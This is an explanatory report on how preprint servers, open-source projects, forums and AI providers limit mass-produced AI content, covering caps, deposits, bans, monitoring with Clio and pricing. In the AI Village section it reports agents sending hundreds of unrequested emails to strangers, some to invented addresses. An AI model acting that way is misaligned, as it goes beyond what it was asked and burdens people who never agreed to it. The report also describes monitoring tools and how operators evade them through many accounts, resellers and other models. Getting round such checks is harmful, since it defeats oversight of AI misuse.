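The first result is discouraging. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, up 4.4% from September, compared with average monthly growth of about 2.8% over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge the cap by, and submissions might have risen more without it.

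A cap on submissions per person reduces the total more when fewer people send the excess. Suppose 700 authors submit one paper each and another 30 submit ten each, for a total of 1,000. A cap of two papers per author cuts the total to 760. If the extra 300 papers come instead from 300 people who each used AI to write one, the same cap removes none. Heavy submitters can also get around arXiv's rule, because it applies to whoever uploads the paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have their members take turns uploading.

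Avasthi (2026), in a blog post organized with Claude's help, objects that arXiv now ties the pace of science to how much time its volunteers can spare. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory may have more than two good papers a month to submit. This is a fair objection to a permanent cap, though the volunteers' time is limited with or without one.

Growth also seems uneven across fields. Avasthi puts the increase in arXiv's AI category at more than sixfold in two years. But an earlier analysis by the economics newsletter paulgp found that machine-learning papers were growing at 18% a year both before and after 2024, and that at most outlets growth in economics papers had risen only modestly. The two figures may cover different categories. If submissions have not surged in some fields, a cap across every field restricts authors in those fields for little benefit.

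curl limits unfinished work instead of monthly output. Contributors used to be able to have more proposed code changes open at the same time, but in October the project reduced the number to two, whether or not they use AI, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, explains. Somebody whose changes are good can finish one and send the next, so this limit slows careless contributors more than careful ones.

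### Fees, deposits and rewards

A refundable deposit could make careless submissions expensive while costing careful people little. Suppose a project takes a $20 deposit with each report and keeps it only if the report is plainly careless. Someone whose reports are plainly careless 2% of the time would lose 40 cents per report on average, while someone whose reports are plainly careless 95% of the time would lose $19.

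Twenty dollars is a lot of money in some countries, and many people have no way to send payments abroad. Reviewers would also have to defend each decision to keep the money. When Clarkesworld closed to submissions, its editor, Neil Clarke, worried that new barriers would shut out new and international writers.

arXiv has something like a deposit that costs no money. Avasthi points out that rejected papers count towards the monthly limit, so an author who sends a careless one loses half of that month's allowance. The drawback is that an author whose paper a moderator wrongly rejects loses it too.

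curl used to give people a reason to gamble, because it paid for reports of real vulnerabilities. A 1% chance of a $1,000 reward, for example, is worth $10, which is plenty for a report that takes a minute to generate. The project ended these payments on February 1, 2026, after genuine vulnerabilities had fallen below 5% of reports. By April that share was back to about 15 or 16%, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, and slop was no longer a problem.

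Ending the reward may have discouraged some people who were gambling on a payout, but it probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which would be surprising if people had mainly been sending them for money. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend. Better AI tools are a more likely cause.

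### Reputation checks, disclosure and bans

arXiv used to accept an academic email address as sufficient proof that a new author belonged there. Since January 2026 a new author has needed an endorsement from an established one. The archive had already stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review elsewhere. The Decoder notes that these had never officially been accepted types of paper, though moderators had let some through.

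Asking people to admit they used AI works badly when admitting it counts against them. curl added a form that required reporters to declare AI use, and LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that it worked for three or four reports. Stenberg then tried banning reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat.

A ban is a stronger threat on arXiv, where authors can lose their reputation and their endorsement. In May 2026 the archive said it would suspend authors for a year if a paper contained clear proof that they had not checked a model's output. 404 Media reports that after the suspension, authors must get papers through peer review before posting them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the proof must be "incontrovertible". Examples are references to papers that do not exist and a leftover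 instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers.

This standard protects authors from the mistakes of AI detectors, because they can see the evidence against them and answer it. But anyone who deletes the leftover instructions and checks the references can still submit a worthless paper. Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

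In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors allowed administrators to delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it contained signs that nobody had reviewed its AI-generated text. Invented references count as signs, as do remarks addressed to the person who typed the prompt. In March 2026, the editors prohibited using a language model to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for light copy-editing and translation. This broader rule is harder to enforce because competent AI text may contain no such signs.

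On Reddit, each community sets its own rules on AI content. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 moderators in the summer of 2023, all from communities that restricted it. The moderators worried about inaccurate posts, the loss of contact between people, and extra work for themselves. They looked for signs of AI in the writing and in the account's behaviour, which was slow and unreliable, and they were wary of accusing members wrongly. Some felt that stating the rule had been enough to make AI posts no worse a problem than other bad posts.

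Few subreddits had rules on AI in late 2024. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025) compared the same 227,737 subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The share with rules on AI more than doubled, but only to 1.2%. Among the largest 1% of subreddits in 2024, 17% had them. Communities devoted to art or celebrities were more likely to have such rules, and social support groups were less likely. These figures are now two years old.

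Few studies have measured the effects of a ban. The one that Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman cite found that banning AI-generated content on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, reduced both the number and the quality of questions and answers. But Stack Overflow introduced its ban within a week of ChatGPT's release, just as many users were starting to ask ChatGPT instead. The two causes are hard to separate, so the study is weak evidence that bans do harm and no evidence that they help.

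### Closing for a while

The magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions on February 20, 2023, after receiving about 700 stories by people and about 500 by AI that month. At that rate, each day of closure delayed or turned away some 35 stories by people. The magazine reopened in March and still refused AI-written work. A gentler alternative to closing would be to read suspicious stories last, so that a wrongly suspected writer waits longer but still gets read.

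curl took no vulnerability reports at all from July 1 to August 3, 2026, a break that Stenberg called the "summer of bliss". Its purpose was to let the maintainers rest, and it did not reduce the flow for long. In October the project had a stretch of about ten new reports a day. Closing is also riskier for software than for fiction, since attackers can look for the same flaws while nobody is accepting reports.

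### When the submissions are worth having

Reports to curl have changed so much that the case for banning AI-assisted ones has largely gone. Stenberg wrote in October 2026 that all of the hundreds received in recent months involved AI, and that most were accurate but far too long. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replies to people who still tell him to do so that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI found it would leave curl's users exposed.

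With seven reports a week and a 15% success rate, curl would learn of a real vulnerability about once a week, compared with about once every six weeks at 3.5 reports a week and 5%. But good reports also take longer to deal with, because somebody has to understand the flaw, fix it and write a public notice.

Anthropic offers vulnerability scans to important open-source projects, and its scan of curl illustrates the new burden. curl's maintainers had asked to join the programme, and on November 5 they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that five were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The fix suggested in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability that the report warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something to fix, though mostly problems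 that no user had run into. Thirteen days later, 11 of the bugs still needed attention, and Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

A rule against spam or low-quality content would not cover such reports, since most of them are correct. The team needs more reviewers or fewer trivial findings. Since October 26 it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). More than 90% of recent reports fell below high severity. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws before users have the fix.

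The curl maintainers considered dismissing all low-severity reports. But a reporter they turn away can appeal and have somebody else give the report a number in CVE, an international catalogue of vulnerabilities. The project is therefore raising its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

### Who gets shut out

Limits based on reputation most affect people without one. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor for an arXiv endorsement, while an independent researcher may not know anyone to ask. arXiv could publish how many first-time authors seek an endorsement and how many get one, and compare both figures with the previous year's. Without such figures, nobody can tell how much of any fall in submissions comes from losing good newcomers.

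In November 2025 arXiv announced that every paper would need an English version, partly because moderators cannot judge papers in languages they don't read. Physics Today reports that the announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within weeks, which arXiv's administrators called a record. Many authors whose first language isn't English will presumably translate with AI, and they are responsible for any errors the translation introduces.

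Forum moderators may mistake unusual English for machine writing. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman also cite research in which people's guesses about AI use followed racial and gender stereotypes. A complete ban on AI assistance would exclude some people who have dyslexia or find typing painful, even if every idea in their submission is their own.

curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain a problem briefly and clearly in their own "human voice" and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. That is a more reasonable demand than a ban, because it concerns the reader's time and still lets people use AI to find the flaw. For someone who cannot easily write English, a project could accept three sentences in any language with a machine translation underneath. A newcomer could have one submission open without an endorsement, and more once a reviewer has accepted the first.

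## What an AI provider can see and act on

In 2024, AI-generated pictures of Jesus merged with shrimp spread widely on Facebook. According to Weedon and colleagues, spam networks posted many of these images to attract engagement and later sent users to scam sites or pages full of ads. The company that supplied the image generator would have seen requests for odd but harmless pictures. Facebook could see the accounts, the audience and the links, but not the prompts.

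A provider knows what each customer requests, how often, and from which account, but it seldom learns whether the customer published the result. It therefore has trouble judging a single article but can more easily notice when hundreds of accounts request nearly the same one. Pattern-level enforcement means acting on what accounts do over time, alone or together, instead of on single requests.

### Finding patterns across conversations

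Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find such patterns, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). It works in four steps:

1. Summarize. A model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. Cluster. Software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups the summaries whose numbers are similar.
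3. Describe. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. Organize. Clio arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, Clio also protects privacy by discarding clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations and using a model to remove any cluster whose description still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

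In one case, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's usage policy, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were engaged in coordinated abuse, which the policy forbids, and removed them. Clio compares meaning instead of wording, and Tamkin and colleagues say that a search for identical text would have missed several of the abuse attempts it uncovered, possibly including these.

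This is the clearest published example of a provider catching harm that no single request revealed, but Tamkin and colleagues describe it only briefly. They say the accounts were automated and used the free version of Claude, but they don't say how many there were, what happened to the keywords, or whether the spammers came back. Anthropic also relied on its rule against coordination. A thousand unconnected shop owners asking for keywords about garden furniture could form a similar cluster without breaking that rule, and staff would have to decide whether they were doing any harm.

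At 94% accuracy, Clio would put about 60,000 of every million conversations in the wrong category. That error rate is acceptable for a survey but not for closing accounts. Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automatic action based on Clio's clusters alone. Clio also exposed mistakes in the company's other detectors, which had flagged people who wanted help with their CVs or were discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

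### What threat reports cover

Providers describe some of their enforcement in threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Ordinary mass-produced content is not one of these areas. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, so the report would probably not include routine content farms even if the company had closed hundreds of them.

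OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes a content farm. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. OpenAI presumably reported the farm because of the Russian link, and a farm that produced recipes for advertising income would have attracted less interest.

An AI provider can learn about a campaign from the other work its users request, as well as from the posts themselves. OpenAI disclosed one such campaign in June. *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for social media posts criticising US data centers, written as if by Americans. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the same accounts asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They also had ChatGPT polish their work reports.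 A social media platform would have seen only the posts and the accounts that published them.

An ordinary slop producer might leave similar traces, such as a request for a script that uploads videos day and night. Legitimate services also automate their uploads, so such a request would justify a closer look but not closing the account.

An investigation can begin with outside information as well as the provider's own software. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as ways of finding suspicious activity. A tip from a platform may be especially useful for finding slop, since the platform can see that someone has published the material.

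An AI provider can ban an account to stop it from generating more content, but it can't remove what the account's owner has already posted on other platforms. For example, OpenAI traced an AI-edited picture of a data center to a probably inauthentic account on X, but only X could remove or demote the picture.

Google says it uses automated systems and human reviewers to enforce its rules for generative AI, and notifies users of confirmed violations. Its examples of violations include fraud, sexual abuse material and attempts to get around safety protections, but not spam, which the rules also prohibit. After repeated violations, Google may restrict a person's use of its AI products, their Google account, or both. Users can appeal. Restricting someone's Google account for publishing too many mediocre articles would be hard to justify.

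### Instructions to the model

A provider can also influence how the model responds to a request. Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. The document says that Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, which often fail to cover new situations.

Anthropic wants Claude to take care with requests that are legal but moderately harmful to other people or society. Claude is meant to consider, among other things, how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether the user could easily get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic accepts that Claude will sometimes do mildly harmful things in grey areas, because the company and its business customers have other safeguards. It also warns that refusing is never automatically safe, since it can block legitimate work.

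Anthropic's constitution suggests an exercise that bears directly on mass production, in which Claude imagines that 1,000 different people have sent the same message and chooses the best response to all of them. The constitution recommends this because Claude's replies are "more like policies than individual choices". Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little damage or is very useful to everyone else.

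Imagining 1,000 people sending the same request deals with a mixture of good and bad intentions, which is a slightly different problem from cumulative harm. All 1,000 might simply want website traffic. If each receives 200 articles, together they will publish 200,000, and readers may be worse off although nobody meant harm. To cover this case, the model would also have to consider what happens if everyone uses the answer as intended, which it can't estimate well from one conversation.

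Anthropic wants Claude to avoid damaging the structures that support public discussion and people's ability to think for themselves. But its guidance here focuses on manipulation and unhealthy dependence on AI, and doesn't discuss large volumes of mediocre writing. The constitution's strict honesty standard doesn't settle whether Claude should produce such writing either, because it applies only to what Claude sincerely asserts. Writing a persuasive essay on request isn't lying, so whether to write it depends on the harm it might do.

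OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, since revised, OpenAI acknowledged that a model can cause harm by following instructions, but told its models to follow them unless they fall into specific categories that require a refusal or a limited, safe answer. A request for bulk articles seems unlikely to fall into one of these categories. Anthropic's approach leaves a model more room to hesitate over such a request, although both companies' models would probably write the articles.

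### A request for 200 articles

Suppose someone asks for 200 articles about kitchen products and says nothing about who they are. The sender might be a shop describing its own stock or someone filling a website to collect advertising income. The model has four obvious responses:

| Response | Effect on the shop | Effect on the advertising website |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | It loses legitimate help | The owner tries another model or requests one article at a time |
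| Ask about the purpose | It answers in a sentence | The owner can lie |
| Add a note that AI wrote the text | It can keep the note | The owner deletes the note |
| Comply | It gets its articles | The owner gets the articles too |

Refusing looks like the worst option. If 800 of 1,000 senders were shops and the other 200 were website owners, half of the website owners might switch to another model when refused. The refusal would then turn away eight shops for every website owner it stopped. These proportions are invented, and many of the shops could switch too, but website owners would need to be far more common for a refusal to make sense.

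Honest people can easily explain what the articles are for, but asking doesn't stop anyone who is willing to lie. It would be more useful to ask what information the articles should be based on. A shop can supply specifications, prices and photographs, whereas someone with only a list of product names would be asking the model to invent the details. Claude or ChatGPT could offer to write the articles from real information and decline to make up test results. This would improve the honest customer's articles and slow careless production a little.

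The model should also ask its question early. Askell and Carlsmith compare the model to a surgeon, who should raise doubts before an operation instead of stopping halfway through. A user who receives 90 articles and then a refusal has lost time and has an unfinished website.

A request for 200 reviews of one blender, each in the voice of a different satisfied customer, calls for a different response. Most people who send that message probably intend to deceive shoppers, and Anthropic's usage policy explicitly forbids fake reviews. Exceptions include a programmer who needs sample text to test a shop's website. A disclosure works better here than it does for articles, because the programmer won't mind if every review begins with "sample review". But a dishonest seller could remove that label with a single search-and-replace, so refusing is reasonable when nothing in the conversation suggests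 testing.

None of these responses helps much against a producer who requests one article in each of 200 separate conversations. Only the provider's monitoring could connect those conversations. It therefore makes sense for the model to help with most individual requests, and for the provider to rely on account-level evidence when the concern is volume.

### Messages that nobody requested

Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, can produce spam without any user asking for it. In AI Village, a project run by the nonprofit Sage, several models each have a computer and an email account and pursue a shared goal in public. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) describes what happened after the organisers asked ten agents on December 22, 2025 to perform as many acts of kindness as possible by the end of the week, and to get confirmation that people appreciated each one.

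The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails. On the first day, one running Claude Haiku sent 24 and one running Claude Opus sent 11. The agents built elaborate tracking sheets to prove they had sent each message, but received very few signs that anyone welcomed the emails. By Christmas Day, the only confirmed positive reply had come from a chair-caning business. These details come from a summary written by a Claude model, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes.

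In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) used the project's logs to independently reconstruct how the Opus agent emailed Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. The agent found his email address by adding a few characters to the web address of one of his public code changes, which reveals the author's email. It then wrote six paragraphs of praise, sent them on Christmas Day, and checked that the number of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59. Pike responded with a furious public post. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." to the email he received.

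Willison objected mainly that nobody reviewed the messages before they reached strangers. The project had already had a warning that autumn, when in two weeks its Claude agents wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most with errors. Many never arrived, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, told Willison that the wasted time was probably minimal but that he should have acted sooner. The waste does seem minimal for a single experiment. If 300 people each spent a minute on an email, they lost five hours in total. But if 10,000 people gave their own agents a similarly vague goal, and each agent sent as many emails, recipients would lose 50,000 hours, even though none of those users had asked for spam.

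On December 26 the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and the agents stopped. The organisers then extended the rule to comments and proposed changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. Willison at first thought disabling the email accounts would be better, but concluded that the agents also needed instructions, because an agent with a web browser could register a new account elsewhere.

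Providers could make agents ask the user by default before contacting a stranger, with one approval covering a defined list of people. A charity could then approve 500 messages to its own donors at once. This would be a clear application of standards that Anthropic and OpenAI already set. Anthropic holds behaviour that nobody requested to a higher standard than behaviour a user explicitly asked for, and emailing Rob Pike was the agent's own choice. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

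User approval would not be enough if the user approves everything, but it would at least make a person responsible for each mailing, which the kindness experiment lacked. Willison (2026) called for human approval again in May, after an agent in another experiment sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own mistaken orders.

Agents also let the provider see more than it usually can. When a model operates an email program, the provider processes the recipient's address, the text and the click that sends the message. After Anthropic enabled Claude to operate computers in October 2024, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability to look for unexpected harms. A similar check could count how many strangers each account's agents contact.

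### Privacy, paternalism and evasion

To find mass producers, a provider must also analyse lawful customers' conversations, and people tell chatbots a great deal about their health, work and families. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum cluster size and its final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Even with all protections on, summaries may reveal too much. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about ways to extract private information from such systems. Civil-society experts whom Anthropic consulted also asked about government access to the data.

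These are good reasons to monitor less for slop than for weapons or fraud. A provider could begin with measures that reveal little about anyone, such as how many long texts an account generates in a day and how similar they are. Staff would read conversations only if other evidence suggested that an account was breaking a rule, for example by being part of a network of fake accounts. This would miss some people who produce slop, but the harm from a few more low-quality articles doesn't justify reading private conversations.

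A second objection is that adults should decide for themselves what to write. This is persuasive when the only complaint is that the writing is bad. Somebody who publishes 500 dull poems on their own website imposes nothing on people who don't visit it. The objection is much weaker for 200 mistaken bug reports, because the volunteers who must read them never agreed to take part. Providers could largely avoid paternalism by basing their decisions on where material goes and who has to deal with it, and leaving questions of taste to readers.

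A provider may see a business customer's many clients as a single account. A marketing company with 5,000 clients, each ordering 20 articles a month, would appear as one account generating 100,000 articles a month. Cutting it off would punish every client for what a few might have done. The company could attach a random code for each client to its requests, which would let the provider notice unusual volume from one client without learning anyone's name. Some businesses have contracts under which the provider does not retain their data, and Tamkin and colleagues excluded those customers from Clio. Those businesses would have to look for patterns themselves.

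Conversely, one operator sometimes hides behind many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a network that resold access to the company's models through more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. If the operator used each account to write 50 articles a day, which might look like normal use by a small business, the network could produce a million a day. A limit on each account would restrict honest heavy users more than this operator, so the provider would first have to discover that one operator controls the accounts.

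People can also switch to another model, including an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without supervision. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people OpenAI bans increasingly use several models. In one case, a Russian operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator also used more than one model. These were determined groups, and less committed producers may give up sooner. The teenager in Burkina Faso who made clips on a phone would probably struggle to run a large video model himself, but he could easily switch to another app.

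No provider has published how many banned producers stop, switch models or open new accounts. Without that information, it is sensible to prefer measures that would be worthwhile even if half of the producers they target moved elsewhere. Asking agents to get approval before emailing strangers meets that standard because it inconveniences honest users very little, but refusing all requests for bulk writing does not.

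### What providers publish and could share

Providers now publish much more about their rules and most serious cases than about the volume of ordinary cases. Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports and the documents that guide their models' behaviour. OpenAI has also released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. Anthropic's *System trust reporting* links to reports required by European Union law, which cover moderation, enforcement and complaints for some features of Claude.ai.

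It would also help if each provider reported how many accounts it warned, limited or banned for spam, and how many appeals and reversals followed. Providers could also estimate what share of their traffic goes to bulk articles, reviews and video scripts. At Clio's 2024 rate, analysing a million conversations would cost about $490, so money is not the obstacle. The results in the 2024 paper leave out business customers, but the estimate would have to include them because they may well do most of the bulk production.

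Sharing information with platforms could help more directly. Anthropic says it shares information about malicious operations with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. For slop, it could share much less. If YouTube found 12 channels publishing nearly identical scripts, it could send those public scripts to Anthropic. Anthropic could search for them and reply only that one account generated them all, that several did, or that it found no match. YouTube would learn whether the channels were probably connected without receiving anyone's name or conversations.

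A person would still need to check each match, because copycats reuse each other's scripts and some connected channels are legitimate. The lack of a match would prove little, since the producer may have used another model or edited the text heavily. The two companies could test the arrangement on a few hundred channels that YouTube had already investigated, count how often the answers were right, and publish the result before using matches to penalize anyone.

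## Price, volume and product design at the AI provider

An AI provider can also discourage mass production without reading conversations or judging anyone's writing. It can limit how much each customer generates, charge more for large volumes, ask bulk customers who they are, slow down automatic publishing, or keep the output inside its own product. Software can apply most of these rules by counting. But counting can't distinguish a shop from a content farm that generates the same number of articles.

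Weedon and colleagues discuss some of these options as "creator-side friction", including prompts that encourage people to disclose AI use, limits on bulk publishing, and restrictions on tools that post automatically. They expect these measures to leave room for experiments while making a large slop farm more laborious to run. But they call their list a preliminary map, don't recommend anything on it, and offer no evidence that any of the measures works.

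| Measure | What it stops | What it costs legitimate users | How producers evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation cap | One account making thousands of items | Agencies and shops with large orders have to wait | Open more accounts |
| Price that rises with volume | Items that each earn very little | Translators and retailers pay more | Stay below the threshold on each account |
| Checks on bulk customers | Anonymous bulk buying | Paperwork and delay, especially for new businesses | Buy through a reseller |
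| Friction on automatic publishing | Unattended posting | Extra clicks for anyone with a schedule | Post with a separate script |
| Containment | Output leaving the product | Musicians and film-makers can't release their work | Record the output as it plays |

### Caps and surcharges

OpenAI capped free use of its video app Sora because generating video was expensive. In October 2025 it began selling packs of ten extra videos for $4, and the following month it cut the free allowance to six videos a day. Six a day is still about 180 a month, and someone with ten accounts could make 1,800. The paid videos cost 40 cents each, so a producer who earns $1 per 1,000 views would need 400 views to pay for one.

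To discourage bulk production, a provider could raise the price per item as a customer's volume grows. Subscriptions usually lower it. For example, the music generator Suno's $30 plan includes four times as many credits for making songs as its $10 plan, so each credit costs less.

Suppose that a producer earns $1 per 1,000 views, roughly the top rate for Adavia Davis's network, and that each video gets 5,000 views. The video earns $5. If it costs $2 in model fees and nothing else:

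surcharge that ends the profit = $5 − $2 = $3

This surcharge would soon be too small if model fees kept falling. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If video fees fell that fast, the producer's costs would develop as follows:

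| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fees per video | $2.00 | $0.15 | $0.01 |
| Fixed surcharge that ends the profit | $3.00 | $4.85 | $4.99 |
| Percentage surcharge that ends the profit | 150% | About 3,150% | About 42,000% |

A fixed surcharge never has to exceed $5, because the video earns no more than that. A percentage surcharge shrinks as the fees fall, so even a 500% surcharge, which would raise the cost of the video to $12 at first, would let the producer profit again after about four months.

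Epoch's estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It is not a price index for video, and, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes, it does not measure average prices. The rate also varies a lot between tasks. In one example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the cost of answering a PhD-level science question fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, far faster than 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower overall rate of five- to tenfold a year. At fivefold, the 500% surcharge would last about six and a half months.

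A fixed charge per item has a clear advantage over demotion because it falls hardest on the producers who spend and earn least per item, while a moderate cut in views tends to drive out those who spend more on each video. A $5 charge would hardly matter for a documentary that costs Davis $60 to make. Inception Point's average podcast episode costs $1 and earns about $3.45 at five cents a listener, so a $2.45 charge would wipe out its profit.

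A teacher whose videos earn nothing would pay the same charge. A provider could avoid most of that harm by exempting the first 20 videos a month, but a producer who wanted 500 could then spread them over 25 accounts. The charge would therefore work only as well as the provider can link accounts. Large legitimate customers would still pay it, and many could negotiate or leave.

### Bulk customers and automatic publishing

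Until 2022, OpenAI required developers to get its approval before launching an application. A provider could apply a lighter version of this rule only to very large customers, asking anyone who generates more than, say, 10,000 long texts a month for a name, a line of business and the main places where the material will appear. Most customers could answer in a few minutes. The provider would then know which accounts belonged together and whom to contact if a platform complained, though the answers would not prove that the texts were any good.

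Such checks are hardest on people whose documents a foreign company can't easily verify, and on new businesses that have no website yet. An anonymous producer can also avoid them by buying access from a reseller that has passed the checks itself, unless the provider requires resellers to check their own customers.

An AI provider could add friction to publishing simply by requiring a person to approve each item. If each approval takes 30 seconds, three videos a week would take someone a minute and a half, while Inception Point's 3,000 weekly episodes would take 25 hours. A weather service that publishes 3,000 local forecasts would need an exemption, because the delay would make its forecasts less useful.

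The provider can impose this step only if its own product posts the content. Weedon and colleagues describe tutorials that teach people to chain several tools, for instance Claude for research, ElevenLabs for the voice and Kling for the video. The producer can then upload the result with a short script, which any capable model will write. Approval therefore works much better for products with a built-in "publish" button and agents that post on a user's behalf than for a model that only returns text.

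### Keeping songs inside the product

Containment has gone furthest in music. Universal, Sony and Warner sued two song generators, Suno and Udio, for copyright infringement in 2024. Udio settled with Universal in October 2025. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*, the companies agreed to keep users' creations in a "walled garden" until they launched a licensed service in 2026. People could still make and play songs on Udio but could no longer download them.

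Paying customers were furious. RouteNote's *Udio stops user downloads after UMG deal* describes how Udio reopened downloads for 48 hours so that customers could save their work. Udio then ended downloads permanently. It also offered free credits for making more songs, but heise's *AI Music* reports that many users in an online chat had little interest in staying.

Udio tightened the restriction in July 2026 by adding copy protection to its streams, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). The licensed service was still in development that September (ArtistDirect, *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform*, 2026).

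Suno chose to ration downloads. It settled with Warner in November 2025 and introduced the limits on September 3, 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* sets out the terms:

| Plan | Monthly price | Downloads before | Downloads now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | None | Not stated | 7 in total, for personal use only |
| Pro | $8–$10 | Unlimited | 20 a month |
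| Premier | $24–$30 | Unlimited | 60 a month |

Subscribers can buy more downloads. They must use a download on a song before releasing or selling it, even if they get the audio another way.

The change makes exporting a song from Suno much more expensive. A Pro subscription includes enough credits for up to 500 songs a month, according to *Suno Download Limits*, a guide from Suno's competitor Mubert. Someone who exported all 500 used to pay about two cents per song. At 20 downloads for $10, each song costs 50 cents.

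Raising the price of an AI-generated song from $0.02 to $0.50 could make one kind of streaming fraud unprofitable. Suppose a streaming service pays $3 per 1,000 plays, and a fraudster spreads a million fake plays over 10,000 songs to avoid attention. The plays would earn $3,000, but the songs would cost $5,000 rather than $200. The fraudster could use only 1,000 songs, for $500, but each would have ten times as many plays and be easier for the service to notice.

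However, Premier subscribers can still download without limit from Suno Studio, the company's editing software, according to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. This is a large gap because Premier includes enough credits for roughly 2,000 songs a month, so a producer who can automate exports through Studio might still pay only 1.5 cents a song. The exemption protects professionals who need to move work between programs. Suno could keep most of that benefit by capping Studio exports at a few hundred songs a month.

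Users can also get around the cap by recording a song as it plays. Suno's new terms forbid this and allow the company to mark each file with the user's plan and whether the download was permitted. If the mark survives recording, a distributor that can read it could reject songs that nobody had paid to export.

Most hobbyists will barely notice the limit. MindStudio, a software vendor, notes that someone who keeps five or six songs a month stays well below the Pro cap. People with large libraries lose more, because the cap also applies to songs they had already made. A Pro subscriber with 300 old songs would need 15 months to download them all, but Suno gave just over three weeks' notice of the change. The FAQ says that customers who had paid for a year of unlimited downloads can cancel.

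Caps on individual users also do little to limit total exports. If 135,000 Pro subscribers each used their full allowance, they would export 2.7 million songs a month, about as many AI tracks as Deezer receives.

### Why the music companies did it

Suno says its limits will make it "harder for bad actors to mass-export music", and they may well do so. But Warner's settlement announcement, nine months earlier, already included a promise of monthly caps. Suno also has a strong financial reason to satisfy record companies. Universal and Sony are still suing it and want to add enough works to the case to raise the maximum damages above $9 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno’s BMG licensing deal*.

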